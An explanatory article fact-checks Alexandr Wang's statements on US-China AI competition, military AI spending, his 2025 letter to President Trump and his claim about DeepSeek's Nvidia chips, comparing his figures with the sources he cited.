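# Alexandr Wang's statements on AI competition with China, defense and regulation

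## Wang, Scale AI and the July 2023 testimony on military AI

Alexandr Wang is an American technology executive who founded Scale AI in 2016 and ran it until June 2025, when he joined Meta. Scale's workers label images, text and sensor readings so that AI models can learn to find patterns in them. The company also tests models and sells its own software, including Donovan, a decision-support program for government users. *Written Statement* (Wang, 2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, lists OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among the developers using Scale's services. By then Wang was known in Washington for arguing that the United States is in an "AI war" with China.

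The Pentagon is a customer too. The trade outlet GovConWire lists an Army contract worth up to $90.8 million, and in January 2022 Scale AI announced that it had joined an agreement with a $249 million ceiling to develop ways of testing AI for the Department of Defense (DoD). Scale shared that ceiling with many other companies. The DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) reported agreements with 79 vendors and a limit of up to $15 million for each award, and another AI company, DataRobot (2022), advertised the same $249 million. The agreement is a "blanket purchase agreement", which sets terms for orders that agencies may or may not place later. HigherGov's contract database entry *W52P1J22A0073* shows 0 percent of the ceiling used. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) describes a separate agreement whose ceiling had risen fivefold since September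 2025.

Much of what Wang asked Congress to fund in 2023 was work that Scale did. He may have known the problem better than anyone, but he also had a reason to exaggerate it, so his numbers are worth checking.

### The argument from data

Wang, then 26, testified on 18 July 2023 before the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. The other two witnesses were Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at DataRobot. The official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), includes Wang's essay "The AI War and How to Win It".

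Wang began by claiming that the country that works new technology into its forces fastest wins wars. His only example was the atomic bomb, which his parents had worked on as physicists. He then said the Chinese leadership sees AI as a chance to leapfrog the United States by skipping a stage of military development instead of catching up ship by ship.

Wang cited facial recognition as evidence. He told members that American researchers invented the original techniques, but that Beijing paid for an industrial base and used the technology to suppress the Uyghurs, and that Chinese companies and universities came to dominate international computer vision contests. This is decent evidence that the Chinese state can deploy a technology quickly once it wants to. It is less clear whether the pattern extends to other kinds of AI, and Wang himself expected censorship to slow Chinese work on large language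 models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

The military side of the leapfrog idea has better support than Wang gave it. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) studied the purchasing records of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They found that the PLA was investing in undersea vehicles, where the United States has long been ahead, and in systems to jam and blind American sensors, which PLA leaders consider a weak point.

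Wang's case centred on data, and he said everyone in the department needed to understand that "data is actually the ammunition in an AI war". He argued that American forces own the largest fleet of military hardware in the world, but that most of the 22 terabytes of data it produces each day goes to waste.

Wang's written statement cites Defense News' *Pentagon tech advisers target how the military digests data* (2017) for the figure of 22 terabytes. The article reported that General Jack Shanahan gave this as the Pentagon's daily total. According to the official record of the same meeting, the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), Shanahan was describing only what the Air Force's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance operation collected. The figure was also six years old when Wang used it, so the department as a whole surely produced far more in 2023. A larger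 total does little to weaken Wang's complaint about waste, and may strengthen it.

It does more damage to a comparison he based on that figure. Wang told the subcommittee that the DoD generates more data than the PLA "by orders of magnitude", but he gave no figure for the PLA. The 22 terabytes is also not large by commercial standards. Defense News pointed out that Facebook was handling more than 500 terabytes a day in 2012, and Eric Schmidt, the Google chairman who led the board, said businesses handle such volumes easily.

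Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, raised a version of the objection that if data matters so much, a surveillance state with 1.4 billion people should win. Wang replied that data on citizens would be "of very limited help" for military problems. He said commercial models have been trained on almost no military data and would do poorly on military tasks without it. An algorithm that must pick out a vehicle in a radar image, for example, has to learn from radar images of vehicles. Wang called it a "jump ball" whether the United States or China held more military data in usable form.

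Fedasiuk and colleagues partly support Wang on this point. They wrote that the PLA has struggled to get certain data for its weapons, such as the radar signatures used to recognize targets, partly because it has so little recent operational experience. But target recognition is only one military use of AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), a later study of PLA requests to suppliers, found repeated demand for systems that gather news, social media and commercial data to forecast unrest and inform commanders' decisions. Those systems depend on civilian data, so Wang's answer to Khanna was too sweeping.

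### AI Overmatch

Wang packaged his recommendations as a five-part plan called "AI Overmatch".

Wang first called for more investment, arguing that China was outspending the United States. His second proposal, which he called "data supremacy", was for the DoD to turn the data it collects into AI-ready data, meaning data stored, labeled and tagged so that a model can learn from it. He wanted the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to carry out its legal mandate to build a central data repository.

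Wang's third proposal was test and evaluation, which meant checking each system against set criteria before and during use. He proposed this as the way to enforce the department's ethical principles for AI, and he gave much the same answer whenever members asked about guardrails. His fifth proposal was training for the military workforce. He cited Scale's center in St. Louis and its more than 300 jobs, from entry-level labelers to machine learning engineers.

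The fourth part was "pathfinder projects", large, well-funded programs meant to prove a use of AI and lead the rest of the organization to follow. Wang's model was Project Maven, begun in 2017, which applied computer vision to footage from surveillance aircraft so that software could detect and track objects for analysts. He told members that no new AI pathfinder had begun since. He was more careful in his written statement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *In wake of Project Maven, Pentagon urged to launch new 'pathfinder' initiatives* (2023), where he called Maven the largest such project to date and named Army and Navy efforts already under way that could become the next ones. He wanted Congress to make each branch of the military choose a project and fund it properly.

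This proposal seemed the most likely to advance. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman, told DefenseScoop after the hearing that Congress could solve the problem, perhaps with defense money that it appropriates each year but the Pentagon never spends. He said this came to $25 billion a year "by certain estimates".

Wang told Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, that much of the data military platforms collect is wasted because it goes onto hard drives that are then either recorded over or left in a closet. When Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked what he would do if he were king for a day, Wang said he would first set up the repository, then plan how to move as much of the daily 22 terabytes into it as possible, and then plan how to label as much of it as possible. He expected this to take years, and he thought orders from the top would fail unless the person holding the hard drive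 also understood what was on it.

The Defense Innovation Board discussed the same problem in 2017, and its discussion complicates the remedy. Bess Dopkeen, a Pentagon analyst, told the board that offices consistently resist collecting and sharing data because sharing invites oversight and reduces their influence. She thought it was false to assume that the department had large amounts of data in her own field, acquisition, since nobody had collected it strategically. B. Chance Saltzman, an Air Force general, disagreed, saying that the data existed but the department failed to pull it together. Two board members worried that an adversary could steal everything if it were gathered in one place. Others answered that central storage makes it easier to control and log access. Schmidt added that the aim was to reduce thousands of data centers to hundreds, with backups, and that nobody was proposing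 a single store.

Wang's testimony covers the storage problem well and the labeling problem very well. But Dopkeen's problem concerned incentives: offices have reasons to keep their data out of a repository, and creating one does not remove those reasons.

William Keating of Massachusetts asked what Congress could fix in procurement. Wang recommended doubling down on two channels he thought already worked: the CDAO's Tradewinds program and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Scale used both. Wang had mentioned in his opening statement that Scale was building a data system for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle with the Defense Innovation Unit, and Scale AI's *Contracts* lists Tradewinds as a way to buy from the company. Tradewinds is an online marketplace where companies post video pitches. Officials vet the pitches in advance, and a buyer can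 then award a contract without further justification, much as if there were only one possible supplier. The process is quick, and companies already in the marketplace, including Scale, have reason to praise it.

### "Ten times"

Before Wang spoke, Khanna said he understood that China was spending almost ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the United States. Later in the hearing, Wang said that the PLA spends between 1 and 2 percent of its budget on AI and the DoD between 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

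The figures come from his written statement. The PLA spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion on AI out of a budget of $178 billion, or 0.9 to 1.5 percent. The DoD spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion out of $693 billion, or 0.12 to 0.19 percent. Whether the low or the high estimates are compared, China spent about twice as much as the United States in dollars and about eight times as much as a share of budget. Rounding accounts for the difference between eight and ten. In his spoken answer, Wang rounded both ends of the Chinese range up and the low end of the American range down.

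Most of the eightfold difference in the share of military budget spent on AI comes from the difference in the size of the budgets. The American budget in these figures is 3.9 times the Chinese one, so if the two militaries bought the same AI systems at the same prices, China's share would still be 3.9 times as large. Budget share is some indication of priorities, but a poor guide to who ends up with more AI.

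Wang took his dollar figures from a report by Fedasiuk and colleagues, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The summary on CSET's website describes PLA investment in AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military", and the full text describes it as "likely on par". Nothing in Wang's testimony would lead a reader to expect this conclusion.

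The $1.6 billion estimate is based on 18,354 public equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defense companies awarded between April and November 2020. A search for 14 keywords, with false hits removed, found 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, or 1.9 percent. Equipment made up 41 percent of the PLA's budget in 2017, the last year with detailed figures. Applying that share to the official 2021 budget of $209 billion gives about $86 billion for equipment, and 1.9 percent of that is $1.6 billion.

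This estimate extrapolates a long way from a small sample. The 205 AI contracts with a listed price total only about $49 million, with an average of $240,000 and a maximum of $3 million. The method also applies a share of the number of contracts to a sum of money, which works only if AI contracts are about as large as the rest. The researchers called $1.6 billion a floor because the most expensive programs are probably classified and much AI money goes to research instead of purchases. The $2.7 billion at the other end came from an earlier CSET study, which covered defense-related AI research in 2018 rather than purchases. In that study the figure was a ceiling, with the real sum "possibly much less".

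A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Chinese estimate includes autonomous vehicles and the American one does not. Two of the 14 keywords were "autonomous" and "unmanned", and 35 percent of the 343 contracts concerned intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Most analysts of the American budget count autonomy separately, so Fedasiuk and colleagues list another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion of DoD spending on unmanned and autonomous systems alongside the $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion that Wang quoted. Including that spending raises the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion, which changes the comparison. Dividing by the $209 billion budget from which CSET derived its floor, instead of Wang's $178 billion, also changes it slightly.

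| Basis of comparison | PLA | DoD | PLA relative to DoD, in dollars | PLA relative to DoD, by share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's inputs | $1.6–2.7bn of $178bn | $0.8–1.3bn of $693bn | about 2 times | about 8 times |
| With US autonomous systems added | $1.6–2.7bn of $178bn | $2.5–4.8bn of $693bn | about 0.6 times | 2.2–2.5 times |
| The same, with China's 2021 budget | $1.6–2.7bn of $209bn | $2.5–4.8bn of $693bn | about 0.6 times | about 2 times |

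The correction is most reliable at the low end, because the $2.7 billion figure comes from a different method. Taking vehicles out of the low Chinese estimate instead leaves roughly $1 billion, which is within the American range. The public evidence did not show China spending more on military AI, let alone ten times as much. It also does not prove that the United States was ahead, because secret Chinese programs could be large, the two countries count spending differently, and a dollar buys more in China.

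### "Three times"

Wang also told the subcommittee that China was on track in 2023 to spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI". His written statement gives the figures as $14.75 billion for China and $5.5 billion for the U.S. government, a ratio of 2.7.

The first number comes from *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It reports a forecast by the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) for spending in China's whole AI industry. IDC's forecasts cover IT investment in AI by both businesses and government agencies. Wang's $5.5 billion appears to be the US government's own budget request. If so, he compared public and private spending in China with only the spending requested by the US government.

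A like-for-like comparison would look very different. China's $14.75 billion was about a tenth of the world total, so the rest of the world was expected to spend about $130 billion. An earlier release in the series, IDC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022), ranked China second among countries, almost certainly behind the United States.

At the hearing, Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, said that the United States had a great many private investors in AI and asked how it compared with China once their investment was included. Wang conceded that American private investment was "an incredible sum". But he argued that this was no reason for complacency, because military use matters most in war and the United States lagged there: "That is where China is investing 3X more."

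Wang's reply was sound at its core. Venture capital for chatbots does not put a working system on a ship, and commercial models would need military data first, as Wang explained to Khanna a few minutes later. But the "3X" in his opening statement was about governments' AI spending in general, while here he applied it to the military, where his own written figures gave a ratio of two. McCormick was also wrong to believe that China has almost no private industry. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that most of the PLA's 273 AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

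More of the qualifications were lost as others repeated the figures. Slotkin said China was outspending the United States by a factor of at least three and "in some cases 10 times", without mentioning that the comparison was based on share of budget. TIME reported that China was spending three times more than the United States on developing AI tools, without mentioning that the American figure covered only government spending. Defense One (2023) quoted the percentages accurately but omitted the dollar amounts that would have let readers test them. Wang returned to the spending comparison in 2025.

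### What later procurement records show

Better evidence on the PLA now exists, though it concerns what the Chinese military wants more than what it spends. Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They read a large subset closely, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The requests include tools to find American surface and undersea vessels, interfere with satellite signals, make and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

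Wang was right about the PLA's intent. It is trying AI in every domain of warfare and aims much of the effort at American strengths. Its activity may also have grown. Another CSET study, listed alongside *The AI race* (2026), draws on 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample. The researchers assembled the two sets separately, so the comparison is loose.

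The new records provide less support for Wang's claims about scale. Most of the requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among them. They interpret this as experimentation and prototyping by buyers who expect many of the projects to fail. The records again exclude classified programs, and the requests do not show whether a supplier delivered anything that worked. The study does not estimate total Chinese military AI spending, so it does not support a multiple of two, three or ten.

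The PLA is using quick, cheap purchases to reach commercial companies outside China's traditional defense industry, although many of its requests exclude firms less than three years old. Probasco and colleagues see this speed as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its own procurement. Wang had called for the same reform when he spoke to Keating in 2023, and the case for it does not depend on China outspending the United States.

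## The January 2025 letter to President Trump

Wang made the spending comparison again on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, when he bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" and directed readers to a letter on Scale's website with five steps for the new administration.

Wang explained the timing of his letter to the news site Semafor. "They're listening," he said of the incoming officials (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). Wang, a guest at the inauguration, had spent the weekend talking to people joining the government, including some cabinet secretaries, and had found them all excited about AI. He thought that they would move fast and that they wanted the industry's advice. He said the US government had to spend more on AI, and spend it differently, to keep up with China.

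The letter on Scale AI's website has no footnotes or citations. Wang relied on his company's standing, writing that its role in the industry gave it "unique insights" into how governments can adopt AI. Scale knows the subject well, but it also sells the data work that the letter recommends funding. The fifth step concerned safety, and Wang left out export controls.

### The first four steps

Wang's first step was for the federal government to divide its AI spending more like leading technology companies do, and then to exceed China's spending on putting AI into use. He wrote that these companies put about 60 percent of their AI investment into compute (chips and the data centers that house them), 30 percent into data and 10 percent into algorithms, while the US government spends roughly 90 percent on algorithms. He told Semafor that the government's algorithm spending meant work such as academic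 and theoretical research, and that compute and data shared the remaining 10 percent.

The 30 percent for data looks high. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centers, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If they spent half as much on data, as Wang's split implies, that would be $100 billion or more. Scale, one of the best-known data suppliers, paid its data workers worldwide nearly $500 million in 2024. The comparison is rough, because companies also gather data themselves and use data centers to serve customers as well as to train models. But the gap is so wide that Wang probably meant a narrower budget, perhaps the cost of developing a single model.

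He also did not explain why a government should divide its money the way a company does. Governments pay for basic research partly because companies do too little of it. If compute and data together receive 10 percent of federal AI money, giving data alone 30 percent would at least triple government spending in Scale's line of business, even if the total stayed the same.

For the second step, Wang asked for a task force to review every regulation that affects the AI workforce. He wrote that AI could create up to 50 million jobs and add up to $15.7 trillion to global output by 2030, and credited these figures only to "estimates". Both are upper limits for the whole world, so they are little help in deciding which American rules to change, and Wang did not name any. He returned to the subject before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025, asking for policies "flexible enough"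 to let the work of training and evaluating AI systems grow in the United States (Wang, 2025, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*). If he meant looser rules on contract labor, they would benefit Scale, which pays hundreds of thousands of contractors for that kind of work.

The third step was for every federal agency to be AI-ready by 2027, extending to the whole government what Wang had asked of the Pentagon in 2023. By April he had added a "National AI Data Reserve", a central store that all agencies could draw on. He told the committee that agencies had identified more than 1,700 uses for AI but that none had made real progress in using it.

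Wang's fourth step was a plan, to be produced within 100 days, for making the cheapest electricity in the world. The letter gives no figures on energy, but he made the argument more fully that May at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he described China's generating capacity as a line going straight up and America's as roughly flat. Of the letter's steps, this one depended least on anything specific to Scale, because the computing power that AI needs runs on electricity.

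### What happened to "ten times"

In 2023 Wang used the tenfold figure to compare shares of military budgets, rounding up from about eight. In a statement to the Senate that December, he still presented it as a proportional measure of military spending.

In the letter, he wrote that China's government "outspends our government by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption". He no longer mentioned the military or shares of a budget, and most readers would take the sentence to mean that China's government spends ten dollars for every dollar the US government spends.

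Wang may have made a new calculation, since "implementation and adoption" is a narrower category than total AI spending. If 90 percent of American money went to algorithms, a Chinese government with the same total budget could spend up to ten times as much as Washington on everything else. That ratio would reflect only a difference in how the two governments divide their money, but Wang also wrote that the United States was "spending less." Without a source, readers can't tell which comparison he meant.

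In his April testimony, Wang claimed that China spends billions of dollars a year on AI-ready data alone. He attributed this to Scale's own analysis of public materials but gave no footnote for it, though the testimony has dozens of others.

### How far behind China's models were

Wang changed his mind about Chinese language models between 2023 and 2025. According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, he predicted in 2023 that Beijing would probably "squash" much of the technology because the models are impossible to censor. He told another member that China would be "more reticent" to invest in it. These predictions were hard to reconcile with his opening statement, in which he counted more than 79 large language models launched in China since 2020.

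Wang wrote in the letter that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before the letter ran as an advertisement. By April, Wang called the contest "neck-and-neck", with China ahead on data, the United States ahead on compute and the two tied on algorithms. In May, he said that DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen were "certainly on par" with the best American ones. He repeated "neck and neck" in June (Combs, 2025, *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data*).

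In January, Wang told Semafor that the US government has far more data than the Chinese Communist Party in many areas, including national security, but in April he said China led on data. He reconciled the two statements by arguing that almost none of the US government's data is available for training AI. His remedy was for the government to pay to have its data prepared.

Later measurements support what the letter said about the lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, an American one, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months for all open models, using data from the research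 groups METR and Epoch AI.

So Wang was right to drop his 2023 prediction and to say that China no longer lagged by more than a year, but "on par" was too generous. On the index that Mozilla used in September 2026, the top four models were all closed and the next four all open. High scores may also have made the Chinese models of early 2025 look more useful than they were. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay American companies for. China had come much closer by late 2026, but the United States had not fallen behind it, which Wang had warned might happen.

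### A show of hands in Doha

Wang defended the advertisement on 23 February 2025 at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. His interviewer, Felix Salmon of Axios, asked the audience whether they agreed that America must win the AI war. Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) reported that fewer than six people agreed and almost everyone else who voted disagreed. TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025), a hostile account from Turkey's state broadcaster, reported two hands in favor. The audience was not a sample of world opinion, but Wang hoped their governments and employers would choose American AI.

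He told them that nearly every country would end up building on either American or Chinese technology, and that the critical question was which ideologies were "baked into" it. Salmon brought up Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance and asked whether a country in the Middle East, Europe or Africa had a good option. Wang answered that American technology was better and closer to the values of free speech. He also said that AI should reflect cultural differences between countries, and that Scale worked on this.

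That answer suited his business in Doha. The same day, he signed an agreement for Scale to develop more than 50 uses of AI for Qatar's government by 2029, according to the country's communications ministry (MCIT Qatar, 2025). Congress was more receptive to him. The Japan Times described lawmakers welcoming his advice at the April hearing, where Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, told him, "You're becoming a regular up here."

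### Is there a race?

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, opened its spring 2026 critique of the US-China AI race narrative with Wang's advertisement. The article accuses Scale, Palantir, OpenAI, Meta and others of invoking China to win government contracts and fend off regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told its author of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

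Wang had a commercial interest, though the article overstates part of it by crediting Scale with all of the shared $249 million Pentagon agreement. Some evidence suggests he was also sincere. He told CSIS that investors had been skeptical when he took Scale into military work, and that some employees had left over it. Albergotti thought it was a "huge mistake" to dismiss ideas like Wang's as self-interested hype.

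On that question, *Transformer* argues that American policymakers are wrong to think China is racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. China's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population, and it does not mention AGI. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

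This is strong evidence against the idea of a Chinese sprint to AGI. It is weaker evidence against the letter's argument, because Wang wrote there about adoption, data and energy and never mentioned AGI. In April he cited the same AI+ Initiative as proof that Beijing was mobilizing government, industry and the military to put AI to use. He and his critics roughly agree on what the plan contains but disagree about whether it threatens the United States.

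The best argument for Wang's position starts with the small gap between American and Chinese models. If a Chinese model can match an American one within about three months, having the better model protects the United States for only about that long, and the advantage goes to whichever country deploys its models sooner. When his host at CSIS asked what advantage remained once capable models were free to download, Wang similarly answered that the military had to deploy AI quickly, because using it produces data that improves the next system. A CSIS witness told a US commission that China's senior leaders see AI as foundational to economic and military power, and the Chinese military's purchasing requests support that account.

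To support this, Wang testified that the PLA had issued 81 contracts to language model companies in the first half of 2024. However, the newspaper article he cited appears to cover China's public sector as a whole, so many of those contracts may have been civilian.

He also told CSIS that AI's gains compound, so there might be a "winner-take-all sort of dynamic". Evidence up to late 2026 suggests otherwise for models, since followers have kept catching up within months. A short lead could still matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development. But if leads stay short, the economic contest looks less like a war, because AI can improve Chinese factories without making American ones worse.

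The word "war" may also do harm. *Transformer* reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that Washington's talk of global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, and it concerned official policy rather than Wang's letter.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that the country must win the "AI arms race" and that the consequences of losing were "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025). He said the plan had three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, judged that the plan left ethics and safety behind.

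The *2025 AI Action Plan* is closest to Wang's letter on energy, where it proposes faster permits and a larger electricity grid. It also pushes agencies, especially the DoD, to adopt AI faster. Its data proposals are narrower than Wang's, calling for AI-ready scientific datasets but setting no 2027 deadline for the rest of the government's records. Its regulatory proposals are broader, targeting any federal rule that hinders AI, while Wang's second step covered only rules affecting the workforce. The plan proposes nothing like his 60/30/10 split.

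Wang's company, Scale AI, sent recommendations to officials responsible for the plan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale. But OpenAI also asked the administration for faster data center construction and more government use of AI, and cited China as a reason for every proposal. Because several companies made the same requests, the overlap between Wang's letter and the plan is poor evidence that the letter changed anything.

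## The claim about DeepSeek's chips, and export controls

Wang left export controls out of the letter, but they came up when CNBC interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025, two days after the advertisement ran. He said that DeepSeek's R1 model was "the top performing, or roughly on par with the best American models" (quoted in Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S*, 2025). He was comparing R1 with OpenAI's o1.

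The interviewer said Chinese executives had been claiming all week that they were close behind without the most powerful chips. Wang answered "yes and no". According to GoTranscript's transcript, he said, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". The H100 was among the best AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, and US export controls barred its sale to China. Wang said that DeepSeek could not talk about having H100s because of the export controls, and that the controls would limit the company from then on.

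He gave no source, and the interviewer did not ask for one. The claim was also hard to disprove, because a company would deny having illegal chips whether or not it had them.

Wang's claim reached a much larger audience on 27 January, when Nvidia lost about $600 billion in value, according to Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025). Investors had seen how little DeepSeek said it had spent, and feared that if a lab could match o1 so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips. Wang's remark implied that DeepSeek had needed plenty of them. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, also quoted Ted Mortonson of the investment firm Baird, who doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model on weaker chips. Neither Musk nor Mortonson offered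 evidence about what DeepSeek owned. Some people rejected Wang's claim outright, according to Saleem, in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling to China, said DeepSeek's work complied with the restrictions.

### Which chips China could buy

Companies train most large AI models on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia's H100, H800, H20 and H200 GPUs all belong to one generation, called Hopper, but US rules have treated them differently.

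| Chip | How it compares | Direct sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | The generation before Hopper | Legal until the controls of 2022 |
| H100 | The standard Hopper chip | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | Same computing power as the H100, slower links between chips | Legal for about a year, until October 2023 |
| H20 | About a seventh of the H100's computing power, but more and faster memory | Legal until April 2025, then only under license |
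| H200 | Same computing power as the H100, with more and faster memory | Restricted until January 2026, then limited sales with conditions |

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the US government's first export rules, which in October 2022 restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and kept the computing power. Training a large model is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links waste time, but good engineers can recover much of it in software.

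Gregory Allen, who runs the AI center at CSIS, told a House committee that former officials had recognized the problem by December 2022. The government did not act until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over those 12 months, although that total includes other products.

A Chinese company could therefore have bought 50,000 H800s in 2023 without anyone breaking American law, but it could have acquired 50,000 H100s only through smugglers.

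### 50,000 of what?

Eight days after the interview, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, published *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The report also put DeepSeek's supply at roughly 50,000 chips, but it counted all Hopper-generation chips and warned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s. It estimated that about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. DeepSeek also had many H20s on order, and it shared its chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, which also used them for trading.

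On this estimate, DeepSeek had a fifth as many H100s as Wang said. If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the chips together had the computing power of roughly 24,000 H100s, about half of what Wang's figure implies.

Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, posted on X in November 2024, before Wang made his claim, that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Wang may have seen the post or heard the figure secondhand, and changed "Hopper" to "H100". He may also have had his own source. The match between the two figures is weak corroboration because both could come from Patel.

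SemiAnalysis keeps the details of its estimate for paying customers, so outsiders cannot check it either. The estimate does at least separate the chips by type, and it has some support. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use. That fits a large stock of chips but does not show which kind.

Even the 10,000 H100s may not all have been smuggled. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centers, which US rules did not clearly forbid at the time. But SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers, which makes renting less likely.

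### What a training run can show

People who doubted Wang pointed to DeepSeek's own figures. The company reported that training V3, the model it built R1 from, took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The run would have lasted about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it used.

The figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to process each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Dividing by the reported hours gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is a third of an H800's maximum rate at 16-bit precision, and a sixth of its maximum at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work.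 Good engineers can reach that rate, so the run did not require hidden H100s.

But the training run is almost no evidence of how many chips DeepSeek owned. The company could have done it with only 2,048 chips, leaving little capacity for other work, or by setting aside 4 percent of 50,000 chips for two months and using the rest for research, trading and serving customers.

The $5.6 million figure understates what V3 cost to develop because it leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the hardware. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by McKenna, argued that a lab could manage such a cheap run only after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on research, with access to much larger clusters. Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Wang's claim could therefore be true despite V3's low reported cost, but Baker's argument doesn't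 prove it, because DeepSeek could have spent that money on legal chips.

### What came out later

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, repeated that accusation a year later. Nvidia replied to the official's claims that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements could be true, since a company can own chips it did not use for its published models. The official supports Wang on the type of chip, but gave no number and no public proof.

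That September, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s for $294,000, and it acknowledged using A100s as well. The $294,000 covers only the work of turning V3 into R1. At $2 per chip-hour, it pays for 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips. The A100s were no surprise, because High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of them in 2021, before any restrictions.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about internal Nvidia documents. He said they showed Nvidia's engineers helping DeepSeek train its models in fewer GPU hours, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek in spotlight* (2026). Moolenaar noted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary customer and that no military use was publicly known at the time. His letter gives 2.788 million H800 hours for V3, the same figure DeepSeek published.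 The figure could be confirmation from inside Nvidia, or the letter could just be repeating DeepSeek's number.

Press reports in 2026 said that DeepSeek had also obtained newer restricted chips. If so, the company could get around the controls, but we cannot infer from this which chips it had when Wang spoke.

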